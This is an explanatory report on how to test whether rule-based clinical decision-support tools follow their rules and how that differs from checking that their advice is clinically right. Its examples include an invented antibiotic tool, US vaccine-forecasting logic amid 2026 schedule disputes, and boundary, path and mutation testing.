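# Testing whether a clinical decision-support system follows its rules, and how that differs from testing whether its advice is right

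## Rule-based clinical decision support and the two questions a test can ask

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician or a patient advice about a particular patient. SNOMED International, which maintains a coded vocabulary of medical terms for electronic health records, explains how these systems work in its guides to decision support. Its *Overview* describes a simple case in which a patient's record lists an allergy to penicillin, a doctor orders amoxicillin (a type of penicillin), and the system displays a warning about the allergy.

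A clinical decision-support system is rule-based when it produces advice by applying explicit conditions that people wrote, rather than patterns a computer learned from data. MYCIN, for example, used rules in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections and recommend antibiotics. A tester who has the rules and a patient's details can work out what the system should output before running it, then check whether the actual output matches. Testing whether the rules give good advice requires a different kind of evidence.

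### The parts of a rule-based tool

SNOMED International's *Logical Architecture* describes the usual structure of a clinical decision-support system. Patient data come from the health record and from what the clinician has just typed in. A knowledge base holds machine-readable rules developed by experts in the field. An inference engine compares these rules with the patient's data to determine which actions follow, and a communications component delivers the result to the user's screen.

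*The iOSC3 System* (Martínez-Romero, Vázquez-Naya and colleagues, 2013) describes iOSC3, a tool built with a cardiac intensive care unit in Vigo, Spain, that has all of these parts. Its data are the patient's vital signs, read from the bedside monitor, and the current state of the pumps that infuse drugs. Its knowledge base contains IF-THEN rules that represent the unit's treatment protocol, along with a formal list of concepts and how they relate (for example, that cardiac index is a vital sign). The engine is a general-purpose reasoning program called Pellet. The output is a recommended change to the infusion rates, and if the doctor accepts it, the software adjusts the pumps. An error could come from a misread monitor, a badly written rule, a fault in the engine or a garbled message to a pump.

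The rules tend to follow one pattern, which SNOMED International's *Rules* gives as "ON event IF condition THEN action". For example, a doctor orders a drug (the event). If the patient is pregnant and the drug contains warfarin, a blood thinner (the condition), the tool alerts the doctor and suggests an alternative (the action). Conditions can combine several facts, including numbers. In another of the guide's examples, a patient who is already taking the heart drug digoxin arrives in the emergency department with chest pain. If the patient's blood potassium result is below 3.0 millimoles per litre, the tool pages the attending physician.

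### Three everyday uses

Prescribing alerts, like the ones for penicillin and warfarin, run while a clinician is ordering a drug. Each concerns one decision, and most orders should not trigger an alert.

Vaccine forecasting determines which vaccines a patient needs at a vaccination visit. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a federal panel of outside experts, issues written recommendations on ages, numbers of doses, intervals and contraindications. Technical and clinical staff then turn these into logic. Each health information system used to do this alone. The outputs of different forecasting engines often varied and did not always match what clinical experts expected, according to *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC now maintains a shared 151-page logic specification, with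 data files and test cases.

Guideline advice covers longer stretches of care. One example is Exandra, a tool for treating type 2 diabetes in primary care. *Analytical validation of Exandra* describes how medical experts at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim worked through the Diabetes Canada guideline chapters, defined the relevant patient parameters, and extracted a treatment recommendation for every combination of them. The resulting rules cover blood sugar, blood lipids, blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs. The CAREPATH project also turned guidelines into rules, but for patients with several chronic conditions. According to *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, each rule has an identifier such as "Hypertension 1" or "COPD 1", a stated purpose such as drug treatment or lifestyle advice, and a triggering condition.

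### Following the rules and being right

For any of these tools, one can ask both whether it does what its rules require and whether its advice is right for the patient.

A tester can check whether a system follows its rules by comparing its outputs with the rules, and made-up patients are enough for this. Testing whether the advice is right for patients requires comparing it with something outside the rules, either the true diagnosis, the judgement of good clinicians, or what later happens to the people treated.

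A clinical decision-support system can follow its rules and still give inappropriate advice. In an example from SNOMED International, a rule displays treatment guidelines for stage 1 chronic kidney disease whenever the code for that disease appears in the record. One patient's record had the code in the past-history section, so the rule fired as written, but the guidelines were inappropriate.

An invented tool shows the separation more fully. Nobody uses this tool, and its rules are much too crude for real prescribing. It chooses between two classes of antibiotic, A and B, by applying five rules in order and stopping at the first one whose condition holds:

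1. If pregnancy status, kidney filtration rate or allergy status is missing, abstain.
2. If the patient is pregnant, abstain.
3. If the filtration rate is below 30, abstain.
4. If the patient is allergic to class A, recommend class B.
5. Otherwise, recommend class A.

The filtration rate measures how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clean per minute, and a low figure means that they are working poorly. When the tool abstains, it states that it gives no recommendation and gives the reason. This is the correct output for many patients. The order of the rules matters when a patient meets the conditions of more than one. For example, a pregnant patient with an allergy to class A meets the conditions of both rule 2 and rule 4, and the tool must abstain because rule 2 comes first.

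Suppose a 54-year-old woman is not pregnant, has a filtration rate of 85 and has an allergy to class A on her record. Rules 1 to 3 do not apply to her but rule 4 does, so the tool follows its rules and recommends class B. But the allergy entry dates from a childhood rash caused by the infection, not the drug. The advice is wrong for her because she is not allergic and class A would have treated her better.

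If class A stands for the penicillins, patients like her are common. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom*, a proposal for the National Health Service, puts the share of people with a penicillin allergy label who turn out not to be allergic on formal assessment at 90%. It estimates that more than 3.5 million adults in England probably carry a wrong label. Wrong labels lead doctors to overuse other antibiotics, and the proposal associates them with treatment failures and more antimicrobial resistance. (The 90% describes people who went through an assessment, so it may not hold exactly for everyone with a label.)

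Rule 4 is still reasonable when a prescriber cannot check the allergy label, because a penicillin could seriously harm the minority of labelled patients who really are allergic. But comparing the tool's output with rule 4 could not reveal the mistake, because the rule requires class B.

The opposite case, in which the tool breaks its rules but gives good advice, requires a programming error. Suppose the software treats a blank pregnancy field as "not pregnant". A 68-year-old man has a filtration rate of 70, no allergies and a blank pregnancy field. Rule 1 makes no exception for men, so the tool should abstain. Instead, it continues to rule 5 and recommends class A, which happens to be the right treatment for him, so his doctor has no reason to suspect an error.

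The same fault is dangerous for a 30-year-old woman who is eight weeks pregnant and whose pregnancy field is also blank. The tool recommends class A for her, which the rules were meant to prevent. A study that only compared the tool's advice with the right treatment would count the man's case as a success, and it could miss the fault if it included few such women. A sensible rule 1 would probably exempt men, but that is a criticism of the rules, and testing the software against them would not reveal it.

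Vaccine forecasting is a current example of the same separation, because two sets of rules are in circulation. In September 2026 the American Immunization Registry Association (AIRA) released data files for the 2026–27 recommendations of national medical societies, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, on influenza, RSV and COVID vaccines. AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support* tells implementers to use these files with the CDC's existing logic specification, and leaves jurisdictions and healthcare systems to choose which guidance they adopt. Where the societies and the CDC disagree, two tools can give the same patient different advice even though each passes a test against its own rules. Finding out which advice is better requires looking at the evidence about the vaccines.

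### What authors mean by "verification" and "validation"

Software engineers have long had a pair of words for this distinction. Unfortunately they do not all use them the same way.

The most common usage follows two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm. To verify a product is to ask whether one is building it right, and to validate it is to ask whether one is building the right product. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, apply this distinction to expert systems, an older name for programs that incorporate a specialist's knowledge. For them, verification includes making sure that the system matches its specification, while validation is more concerned with the quality of its decisions. The difference matters because an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, and the model can be wrong even when the software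 has no bugs. The woman with the mistaken allergy label is an example, at least if one counts the tool's reliance on the label as part of its model. O'Keefe and O'Leary also warn that an attractive interface can make a poorly validated system more dangerous, because users will trust its advice more than they should.

In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece makes nearly the same distinction, between the requirements users specified and those they actually have. Preece considers verification essentially objective, but validation usually subjective to some extent, because it compares formal statements with informal ones.

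Other authors use "validation" for the check against written requirements. Gilstrap's *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, a paper on methods for NASA, quotes a 1988 definition from the Institute for Computer Sciences and Technology, a US standards body. Under that definition, validation determines whether the finished code is correct with respect to the software requirements ("does the output conform with what is required?"), while verification checks each phase of development for consistency with itself and with the phase before it. Both are therefore comparisons with something on paper. Gilstrap treats checking the requirements against the real world as a further task, which may need its own field tests.

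If a tester runs the invented tool on the man of 68 to see whether it abstains, O'Keefe and O'Leary would call this verification, but under the 1988 definition it is validation. Gilstrap gives Boehm's two questions shortly after that definition, as a simpler way of putting it, so a reader could easily think the two usages are the same.

Elsewhere, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece uses "validation" for the whole activity, including verification tests, which give a yes or a no, and evaluation tests, whose results are open to interpretation. Preece counts it as evaluation when testers judge whether a system performs acceptably by the percentage of test cases it handled as expected, even though each case may simply compare the system's output with what the rules require.

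The terminology is still inconsistent. The current standard from the engineering institute IEEE (2025) uses "verification and validation" as a joint name for checking conformity to requirements and fitness for the intended use. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) calls its check of behaviour against rules a "validation process", and regulators use their own terms.

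This report uses more specific names to avoid the problem. *Conformance testing*, which some authors call behavioural testing, means running the tool on chosen inputs and checking its outputs against the specification. The specification is the written statement of what the tool must output for each kind of input, including when it must give no advice. *Clinical accuracy* is how often the tool's advice agrees with the true diagnosis or with the best available clinical judgement. *Outcome-based validation* means studying whether care or patients' health improves when the tool is in use. Otherwise, "validation" and "verification" appear below only where an author or a regulator uses them.

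Clinical accuracy and outcome-based validation both concern whether the advice is right for patients, but they need separate names because accurate advice may not change outcomes. Martínez-Romero and colleagues cite reports that users generally ignore an expert system's unexplained advice, even when they acknowledge that the system performs well overall.

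## What counts as the specification

A tool can only conform to a particular text. For the invented antibiotic tool, that text is a list of five rules. A real tool usually has several candidates for the specification. An expert panel publishes a guideline in prose. Analysts and clinicians turn it into structured rules with named data fields, thresholds and an order of application. Programmers turn those rules into code, and the hospital or clinic that installs the tool adjusts local settings, for example by switching off some alerts.

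A tester has to choose one of these layers as the source of expected behaviour, which is the output the specification requires for a given test case. The tester fixes this output before running the test. The choice of layer determines which mistakes the test can catch. A test based on the structured rules can catch programming errors, but it will miss an analyst's misreading of the guideline, because the code and the expected behaviour both contain it. Working from the guideline itself can catch the misreading too, but the tester then has to interpret the prose, so when the tool's output differs from the expected one, either the analyst or the tester may have misread the guideline.

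*Health Informatics* (2020), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, separates two of the layers. It covers the rules in medication tools, including their evidence and maintenance, and leaves the software that applies them to another document. It also cites a complaint that hospitals typically receive these tools without validated rules, so each has to develop or validate its own. Two hospitals can then run the same software under different specifications, and a test result from one does not carry over to the other.

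### What changes between a guideline and its rules

In *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010) describe this translation in detail, using five French guidelines on high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, smoking, blood lipids and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Their tool flags doctors' prescriptions that depart from the guideline.

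One of their examples is a recommendation to prescribe metformin as first-line treatment for early type 2 diabetes and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor, a drug that slows the digestion of carbohydrates, as second-line treatment. The patient may be at the first-line or second-line stage, and the doctor may have prescribed metformin, the inhibitor or something else, which makes six situations. Three call for criticism, each for a different one. A doctor who prescribes the inhibitor too early should learn that it is a second-line drug. If the doctor prescribes some other drug, the criticism should be that the guideline does not recommend it at either stage.

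The recommendation does not settle all six situations by itself. If a patient has reached the second-line stage and the doctor prescribes metformin again, one could read it as requiring a criticism. Lamy and colleagues accept the prescription because the doctor may be trying a different dose, and they rely on other rules to detect a drug that has already failed.

The term "second-line" also needs a definition. Lamy and colleagues take it to mean that metformin "cannot be prescribed or was not satisfying". Before a computer can apply that definition, someone has to decide which measurement shows that a treatment was unsatisfactory, and after how long. Health records usually lacked information on how well earlier drugs had worked and been tolerated, or held it only as free text, so the team added dialog boxes where the doctor can enter it.

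Guidelines also leave out things every doctor knows, for example that they can lower the dose of a drug that is causing side effects. Without a rule for this, the tool would flag sensible prescriptions as errors. Lamy and colleagues therefore wrote eight generic recommendations that apply across guidelines unless someone records an exception. The rule about lowering doses, for instance, has an exception for bupropion, a drug that helps people stop smoking, because only a narrow range of doses is suitable. Each recommendation had to apply to at least three of their rule sets and seem likely to apply to other guidelines.

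These additions improve the tool, but they make it less clear what the tool should conform to. The guidelines do not contain the eight generic recommendations. It seems best to include these in the specification and label them as additions, so that a clinician can object to one without disputing the guidelines.

Lamy and colleagues checked their translation of the guidelines into rules by rephrasing the rules in ordinary language and asking a physician to compare them with the original guidelines. In all their tests they treated the guidelines as the "gold standard" and did not look for errors in them, so a harmful recommendation in the guidelines would have passed if they had translated it faithfully.

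### Why vaccine forecasting engines disagreed

The teams whose vaccine forecasting engines disagreed were all translating the same recommendations. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) announced changes to the schedule only in clinical language, in publications such as the CDC's weekly bulletin and a reference work called the Pink Book. CDC attributes the differences between engines to the difficulty of interpreting these texts.

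Differences between systems matter because more than one may hold the same child's record. About 98% of US children under six had at least two vaccinations recorded in a registry in 2022, and a clinic's own record system may use a different engine from the registry's. A nurse could find a child listed as overdue for a vaccine in one system and up to date in the other.

An expert panel started work on the problem in April 2011, with members from the CDC, AIRA, the Indian Health Service, registries, software vendors and universities. The project, Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi), now has three products. The logic specification sets out how to evaluate past doses and forecast future ones, largely in decision tables. The supporting data give details for each vaccine, such as minimum ages and intervals. The test cases are example patients, with one spreadsheet for healthy children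 and adults and another for people whose underlying conditions affect which vaccines they need.

Because the details are separate from the procedure, the CDC can change the schedule without rewriting the logic. Its August 2026 data files still use the logic specification of December 2024. The CDC also designed the files so that implementers can edit the data to match state law, local school requirements or another country's schedule.

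The CDC also states that the February 2024 version of the logic specification excludes outbreak recommendations, immune globulin, the route and body site of an injection, precautions, and shared clinical decision-making. The CDC uses the last term for vaccines that a clinician and patient decide on individually, with no default in favour of vaccinating. A list like this helps a tester tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

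### Working through one vaccine rule

The US schedule recommends a first dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at 12 to 15 months of age. An engine must use this to determine whether a past dose counts and when the next one is due.

Suppose a child was born on 10 March 2024 and received the vaccine on 7 March 2025, three days before turning one. On a literal reading the dose came too early. But US guidance also has a four-day grace period, under which a dose still counts if the child receives it up to four days before the minimum age. The logic specification has a decision table for whether a dose came at a valid age. For this child's first dose, the result depends on the date as follows:

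| Date of first MMR dose | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Before 6 March 2025 | No, too early |
| 6 to 9 March 2025 | Yes, within the grace period |
| 10 March 2025 or later | Yes |

A team that knew about the grace period would build an engine that counts the dose and recommends the second dose from the child's fourth birthday, 10 March 2028. If the team had read only the sentence about 12 to 15 months, its engine would reject the dose and recommend repeating the first dose as soon as the child turns one.

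The four-day grace period does not apply to the gap between two different live vaccines, which clinicians should give either on the same day or at least 28 days apart. If the same child receives the varicella (chickenpox) vaccine on 2 April 2025, 26 days after the MMR vaccine, the varicella dose does not count, because both vaccines contain live, weakened viruses. If a team programmed the grace period as a general allowance, the system would wrongly count this dose. The logic specification has separate steps for checking the patient's age, the intervals between doses and conflicts between vaccines, so each can treat the four days differently.

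Even adding months to a date requires a decision. If a dose is due six months after 31 August, the calculation gives 31 February, which doesn't exist, and independent teams might choose 28 February or 1 March. The CDC's logic specification includes a table of general date rules.

Once someone has made all these decisions, a test case can be exact, and the expected results don't depend on how the tester reads a bulletin. The test case gives the child's date of birth and two vaccination dates, and the engine must accept the MMR dose and reject the varicella dose.

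### The split in 2026

This arrangement relied on everyone using the same schedule. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and began appointing replacements. The new committee voted to change several recommendations, and in January 2026 the health department issued a memo that cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other organisations had already sued, and they added the memo to their challenge.

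On 16 March 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts stayed the January memo, suspending it while the case continues (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The order also stayed the appointments of 13 committee members and every vote the new committee had taken. One vote was against thimerosal, a preservative, in influenza vaccines. Another, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), replaced the combined MMRV vaccine (MMR plus varicella) with separate MMR and varicella vaccines.

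AIRA records that the CDC's next release of the supporting data, version 4.65 in August 2026, reversed its earlier influenza and MMRV changes because of the stay. The judge had ruled mainly on whether the government followed the required procedures, but the ruling still changed the expected behaviour of engines that follow the federal schedule. The previous version of the data dated from November 2025, so for about five months after the ruling the newest federal files still contained changes that the judge had suspended. During those months a tester had to decide whether the files or the court order defined the federal schedule.

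The federal recommendation on COVID vaccines for healthy children is harder to determine. In September 2025 the new committee voted to move COVID vaccination from routine to shared clinical decision-making, and Murphy stayed that vote. But the CDC had already made this change for children in response to a May 2025 directive from Kennedy, which the order does not stay. An analyst encoding the recommendation therefore has to answer the legal question of what the stay of the vote restores.

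The August release also keeps the 2025–26 recommendations on influenza, COVID and RSV so that engines can evaluate doses patients have already received. An engine may need last year's rules for a past dose and this year's for the next one, so a test case has to specify a date. The release labels each forecast as routine, high-risk or shared clinical decision-making. Under the January memo, rotavirus vaccination was subject to shared decision-making, but the stay restores the earlier recommendation. An engine that still applied the memo's label would now fail, even if it named the right vaccine and date.

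Meanwhile, medical societies had written their own recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its schedules in August 2025. AIRA's September data files combine the Academy's recommendations with those of societies for family medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and infectious diseases. The files cover only influenza, RSV and COVID, so a state that adopts them still needs another source for measles or polio. AIRA has not issued test cases for the files, although it says it may develop more resources. Each implementer therefore has to write its own expected behaviour. This brings back some of the old problem of implementers interpreting recommendations separately, though the problem should be smaller this time because they start from structured data.

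AIRA's release notes list the changes from the CDC's version 4.65. An engine could hold both versions of the data and pass a test against each, but when a change affects what a patient should receive, a single forecast can match only one version. A developer who reports that an engine "conforms" should therefore name the schedule and data version.

A third list comes from the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), an executive order of 10 August that names 11 diseases against which all children should be immunised. It puts other immunisations in categories for high-risk groups and for shared clinical decision-making. Groom's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, a law firm's note, compares the 11-disease framework to the one the court stayed and points out that the order does not resolve the litigation.

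No engine could run this list as written, because it has no ages, numbers of doses or intervals. Hepatitis A and hepatitis B appear in both the high-risk category and the shared-decision category. Perhaps these vaccines are meant to be recommended for children at high risk and left to shared decision-making for everyone else, but the order does not define high risk. It also calls for giving all childhood vaccines at separate visits "to the maximum extent feasible". A programmer would have to decide what makes a separate visit infeasible and how long to leave between visits.

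The federal schedule may change again. On 6 October, a government lawyer asked the appeals court to lift the order blocking Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One of the judges could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The policy questions were still open on 10 November, when IDSA Reporter published *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

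### Whether a specification can be complete

The five rules of the invented antibiotic tool look complete. Some rule applies to every combination of pregnancy status, filtration rate and allergy status, because rule 5 begins with "otherwise". A tester can go through the combinations and confirm that each has exactly one output.

Some patients are allergic to both classes of antibiotic. The tool records allergies only to class A, so it recommends class B for them under rule 4. A conformance test would find no gap, because the rules produce an output for these patients even though the people who wrote the rules never considered this case.

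One could add a field for allergies to class B, but *Conformance Checking of Executed Clinical Guidelines in Presence of Basic Medical Knowledge* (Bottrighi, Chesani and colleagues, 2012) gives reasons to doubt that enough repairs of this kind would eventually produce a specification that covers every patient. The paper examines how to compare a record of a patient's care with both a guideline and "basic medical knowledge", the general knowledge that physicians use to adapt a guideline to a patient.

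Bottrighi and colleagues argue that the experts who write a guideline usually assume ideal conditions, in which the patient has only the disease in question and no rare features, the physician knows how to apply the guideline properly, and all the necessary equipment is available. They consider it infeasible for a committee to foresee every possible course of treatment for every patient in every condition. They would read a guideline as a set of defaults to follow when the patient and the setting fit its assumptions.

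The guideline and general medical knowledge can conflict, and neither always takes priority. One guideline for heart attacks requires two heart examinations followed by coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. If the patient develops acute heart failure along the way, general knowledge overrides the guideline, and the physician should interrupt the sequence to treat the heart failure first because it threatens the patient's life. Another patient might have unstable angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) and advanced kidney failure. General caution would count against angiography, since the dye could destroy the patient's remaining kidney function and lead to dialysis, but the guideline still requires the procedure and takes priority in this case.

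A simple rule of priority would therefore get one of these two patients wrong. A committee could write down both exceptions, and Bottrighi and colleagues do express parts of basic medical knowledge as formal rules. But they hold that nobody can write down all of it, and they propose capturing only the parts relevant to the guideline at hand. Their software shows the physician how the care departed from the guideline or from basic medical knowledge, and the physician judges whether the departure was acceptable.

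This argument rests on examples and is not a proof. It also concerns whole courses of treatment, in which much more can happen than in calculating a vaccine date. It still seems strong enough to reject the claim that a specification can cover every patient, since patients will always have features for which the tool has no field. A specification can be complete in a narrower sense if it defines an output for every combination of the tool's declared inputs. Testers can check for that, but the check doesn't show that the specification covers every patient.

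### What to do when the specification is silent

New products can create gaps in a specification that was adequate before. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September that US regulators had approved a new influenza vaccine that had tested well in older adults, while the CDC's recommendation process had stalled. Suppose a tester wants to include a test case for a 70-year-old who has received this vaccine, but the engine's data files have no entry for the vaccine. The tester does not know whether the engine should count the dose.

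If the tester decides personally what the right answer is, the test measures agreement with one person's clinical opinion, even though it is called a conformance test. Recording the engine's own output as the expected behaviour would make the engine certain to pass, and later programmers might preserve an accidental output because changing it would make a test fail.

Abstention is correct when the specification requires it, as the invented tool's rules do for pregnant patients. A specification that does not mention a case has not required abstention in it, so abstaining there should not pass automatically. If the owners of the rules would have wanted a recommendation, an automatic pass hides the omission, and a patient may miss a vaccine as a result.

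It is better to treat the gap as a defect in the specification. The tester records the case without an expected behaviour, excludes it from the pass and failure counts, and reports the number of such cases. The question then goes to the people responsible for the clinical rules, because a programmer who fills the gap alone is making a clinical decision. They add their answer to the specification, and the tester can then complete the test case. If a case falls under a declared exclusion, such as the CDC's exclusion of outbreak recommendations, the tester needs to ask only whether the engine should abstain or leave the matter to another system.

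Rule writers can also reduce the harm from gaps nobody has noticed yet. Suppose a software update lets doctors enter "suspected" as an allergy status in the invented tool. The entry is not missing and does not record an allergy, so rules 1 and 4 do not apply. If the patient is not pregnant and has healthy kidneys, rule 5 would apply, and the tool would recommend class A, which the doctor suspects the patient is allergic to. The rule writers could instead limit rule 5 to patients recorded as not allergic, and add a sixth rule that makes the tool abstain in every other case. This change would not have affected any output before the update, but afterwards it would make the tool abstain for patients with a suspected allergy.

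Clinicians may stop consulting a tool with this kind of default if it often gives no recommendation. The default also doesn't help a patient who is allergic to both classes, because the tool would still apply rule 4 and recommend class B. A clinician reviewing the rules would have to notice that they include no check for an allergy to class B.

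## How test cases are built from the rules

When the specification settles a patient's case, a tester can turn that case into a test. Under Rule 3, the invented antibiotic tool must abstain when the filtration rate is below 30. The tester invents a patient who is not pregnant, has no allergy to class A and has a filtration rate of 20. Before running the tool, the tester works through the rules by hand and writes down that it should abstain and give poor kidney function as the reason. The tester then enters the patient into the tool and compares its output with the expected one.

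The test patient should meet the condition of rule 3 and of no earlier rule. If the patient were also pregnant, the tool would abstain under rule 2, and a test that checked only for abstention would pass even if the programmer had left out rule 3. Checking that the tool also gives the expected reason for abstaining provides some further protection.

*Automated Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations for Hereditary Cancer Risk* describes a larger set of such cases for a tool that applies guideline criteria to a family history collected by a chatbot. The tool's developers wrote 192 test cases, at least one for each criterion. Each case pairs an invented family history, in the chatbot's data format, with the correct recommendation.

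Testers invent patients because real records often lack the patients needed to test a rule. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* describes a set of rules on chronic respiratory diseases. The developers had data from a clinical study but could not use it to test most of their rules for COPD, a chronic lung disease. The data also lacked a third of the variables in the rules, and 63 of the 405 personalised recommendations needed at least six variables each. HL7, which sets standards for health data, tells teams in its *Clinical Practice Guidelines* to create test data or test cases when they encode a guideline without a representative data set.

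Where the tester enters the invented patient's data also matters. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* distinguishes tests of the logic alone, which transmit no data, from tests inside a health record system, where testers often had to create or update data by hand to satisfy the rules' timing conditions. Suppose a rule recommends an HIV test 12 months after the last one, and the invented patient was last tested 11 months ago. The rule should not recommend a test now but should two months later, so the expected result has to change unless the tester can fix the date the tool uses as today's.

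### Who supplies the expected answer

For long rule sets, a clinician often works out the expected answers, and clinicians make mistakes. *Offline Testing of the ATHENA Hypertension Decision Support System Knowledge Base* describes a test of ATHENA-HTN, a tool that recommends drugs for high blood pressure. A physician made recommendations for 100 test cases, using the guidelines and a written description of the tool's rules. The physician's recommendations and the tool's had 19 discrepancies. In 15, the tool's recommendations were more complete. In three, ambiguities in the written description had misled the physician. One arose because the developers had not encoded part of the description in the tool.

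Usman, Ashcraft and colleagues later traced the 69 discrepancies from 206 ATHENA test cases to their sources. Twenty came from the domain expert, 20 from the software specification, 12 from the tool's knowledge base, 13 from the test database or test environment, and four from mapping tables. A failed test therefore shows only that the expert and the tool disagree, and someone has to investigate to find the cause. Passed tests get less scrutiny, so if the expert and the tool make the same mistake, probably nobody will find it.

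A separate program can also supply the expected answers. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, tested Watson for Oncology, an IBM tool that relied partly on machine learning and did not show its reasoning. They invented 190 patients with colon cancer and took the expected answers from Oncoguide, software that contains the Dutch guideline as decision trees. In 69 cases, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline did not support. They found no such cases when they compared the same advice with a US guideline.

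If two teams have programmed the same rules, a tester can run both versions and look for differences. Isaku and Laaber (2024), in *LLMs in the Heart of Differential Testing*, did this for the Cancer Registry of Norway, whose rules check incoming data on cancer cases. Across 58 of the registry's rules, they found inconsistencies between two implementations in 22, for example in how they handled rule versions. A difference shows that at least one version is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams may have misread the same sentence in the same way.

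The most traceable method is to derive each test's expected answer from a specific passage of the specification. *A Conformance Test Suite for Arden Syntax Compilers and Interpreters* (Wolf and Klimek, 2016) does this for Arden Syntax, a programming language for medical rules. Wolf and Klimek went through the standard sentence by sentence and wrote 161 tests, recording the section behind each one so that anyone who disputes a test can look up its basis. None of the four programs they tried passed every test. A commercial one failed 22, and an open one failed 141 and computed 5 + 5 as 5. With such a program, a hospital could write a rule correctly and still get wrong advice. Wolf and Klimek acknowledge that they could also have misinterpreted the standard, and they found places where its text and examples disagree.

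A test can't show whether the tool follows its rules if the expected answer comes from the tool's own code, because the tool is certain to pass. This mistake can be hard to spot. For example, if a test script calls the tool's own function for calculating filtration rates, an error in that function changes the expected and actual outputs in the same way, and the test still passes. Saved outputs are still useful for showing that an update changed something.

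### Choosing patients for the five rules

The simplest plan is one case per rule:

| Rule | Pregnant | Filtration rate | Allergic to class A | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 85 | Missing | Abstain (missing data) |
| 2 | Yes | 85 | No | Abstain (pregnancy) |
| 3 | No | 20 | No | Abstain (kidney function) |
| 4 | No | 85 | Yes | Class B |
| 5 | No | 85 | No | Class A |

These five patients would reveal a missing rule or a wrong drug, but none has a filtration rate near 30, so they would miss an easy mistake such as typing "30 or below" instead of "below 30". Boundary testing uses values at and beside the threshold to catch such errors. The tester takes the patient for rule 5 and changes the filtration rate to 29, 30 and 31. The tool should abstain at 29 and recommend class A at 30 and 31. The case at 30 fails if the programmer typed "30 or below", and the case at 29 fails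 if the limit in the code is 29 by mistake. The case at 31 catches cruder errors, such as "not equal to 30", though the patient with a rate of 85 would reveal that one too.

Testing three whole numbers can still miss a rounding error. If a patient's rate is 29.6, the tool should abstain because the rate is below 30, but software that rounds the rate before applying rule 3 would recommend class A. If the laboratory reports decimals, the tester needs a case with a rate like this.

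Path testing uses one case for each route through the logic, from the first check to an output. Rule 1 checks whether any of three items is missing, which gives three paths, and the other four rules add one each, for a total of seven. The tester therefore adds two patients to the original five, one with no pregnancy status and one with no filtration rate. The first exposes the earlier fault, in which the software treats a blank pregnancy field as "not pregnant". The original five do not expose it because their patient for rule 1 lacks an allergy status instead.

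A path ends at the first rule that applies, so the tester can choose the patient's remaining details. The pregnant patient in the table has no allergy. If the programmer had put rule 4 before rule 2, this patient would still get the right output, but a pregnant patient with an allergy would wrongly get class B.

Testing all combinations removes that freedom. Pregnancy status and allergy status can each be yes, no or missing, and the filtration rate can be missing, below 30, exactly 30 or above 30. There are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, few enough to run them all. Rule 1 applies to 24 of them, rule 2 to six, and rules 3, 4 and 5 to two each. Only four of the 36 patients should get a drug, which matters for anyone who scores the results. If the tester uses 29 for "below 30" and 31 for "above 30", the 36 cases also include the boundary tests.

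To find out how good a set of cases is, the tester can plant a fault in a copy of the tool and see whether any case fails. Software engineers call this mutation testing. The four sets of cases do very differently on five planted faults:

| Planted fault | One case per rule (5 cases) | The same plus 29, 30 and 31 (8 cases) | One case per path (7 cases) | All combinations (36 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
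| Rule 4 recommends class A | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Rule 3 applies at "30 or below" | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| A blank pregnancy field counts as "not pregnant" | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Rule 4 comes before rule 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The software keeps only the first two digits of the filtration rate | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

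With the last fault, the tool reads a healthy patient's rate of 105 as 10 and abstains. Even the 36 cases miss this, because none of them has a three-digit rate. The rules treat 31 and 105 alike, but the software may not, so testing all combinations of the categories the tester chose can still miss a fault that affects only some values within a category.

Not every planted change is useful. If the tester swaps rules 2 and 3, every patient still gets the same drug or the same abstention. Only the stated reason changes, and only for pregnant patients with a rate below 30. Two of the 36 cases fail, but only if the tests compare reasons.

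### Coverage in larger tools

Test coverage is how much of the rule logic a set of test cases exercises. The number of possible input combinations grows quickly as a tool gets more inputs. Adding one field for allergy to class B, again with yes, no or missing, would raise the number from 36 to 108, and adding five such fields would raise it to 8,748.

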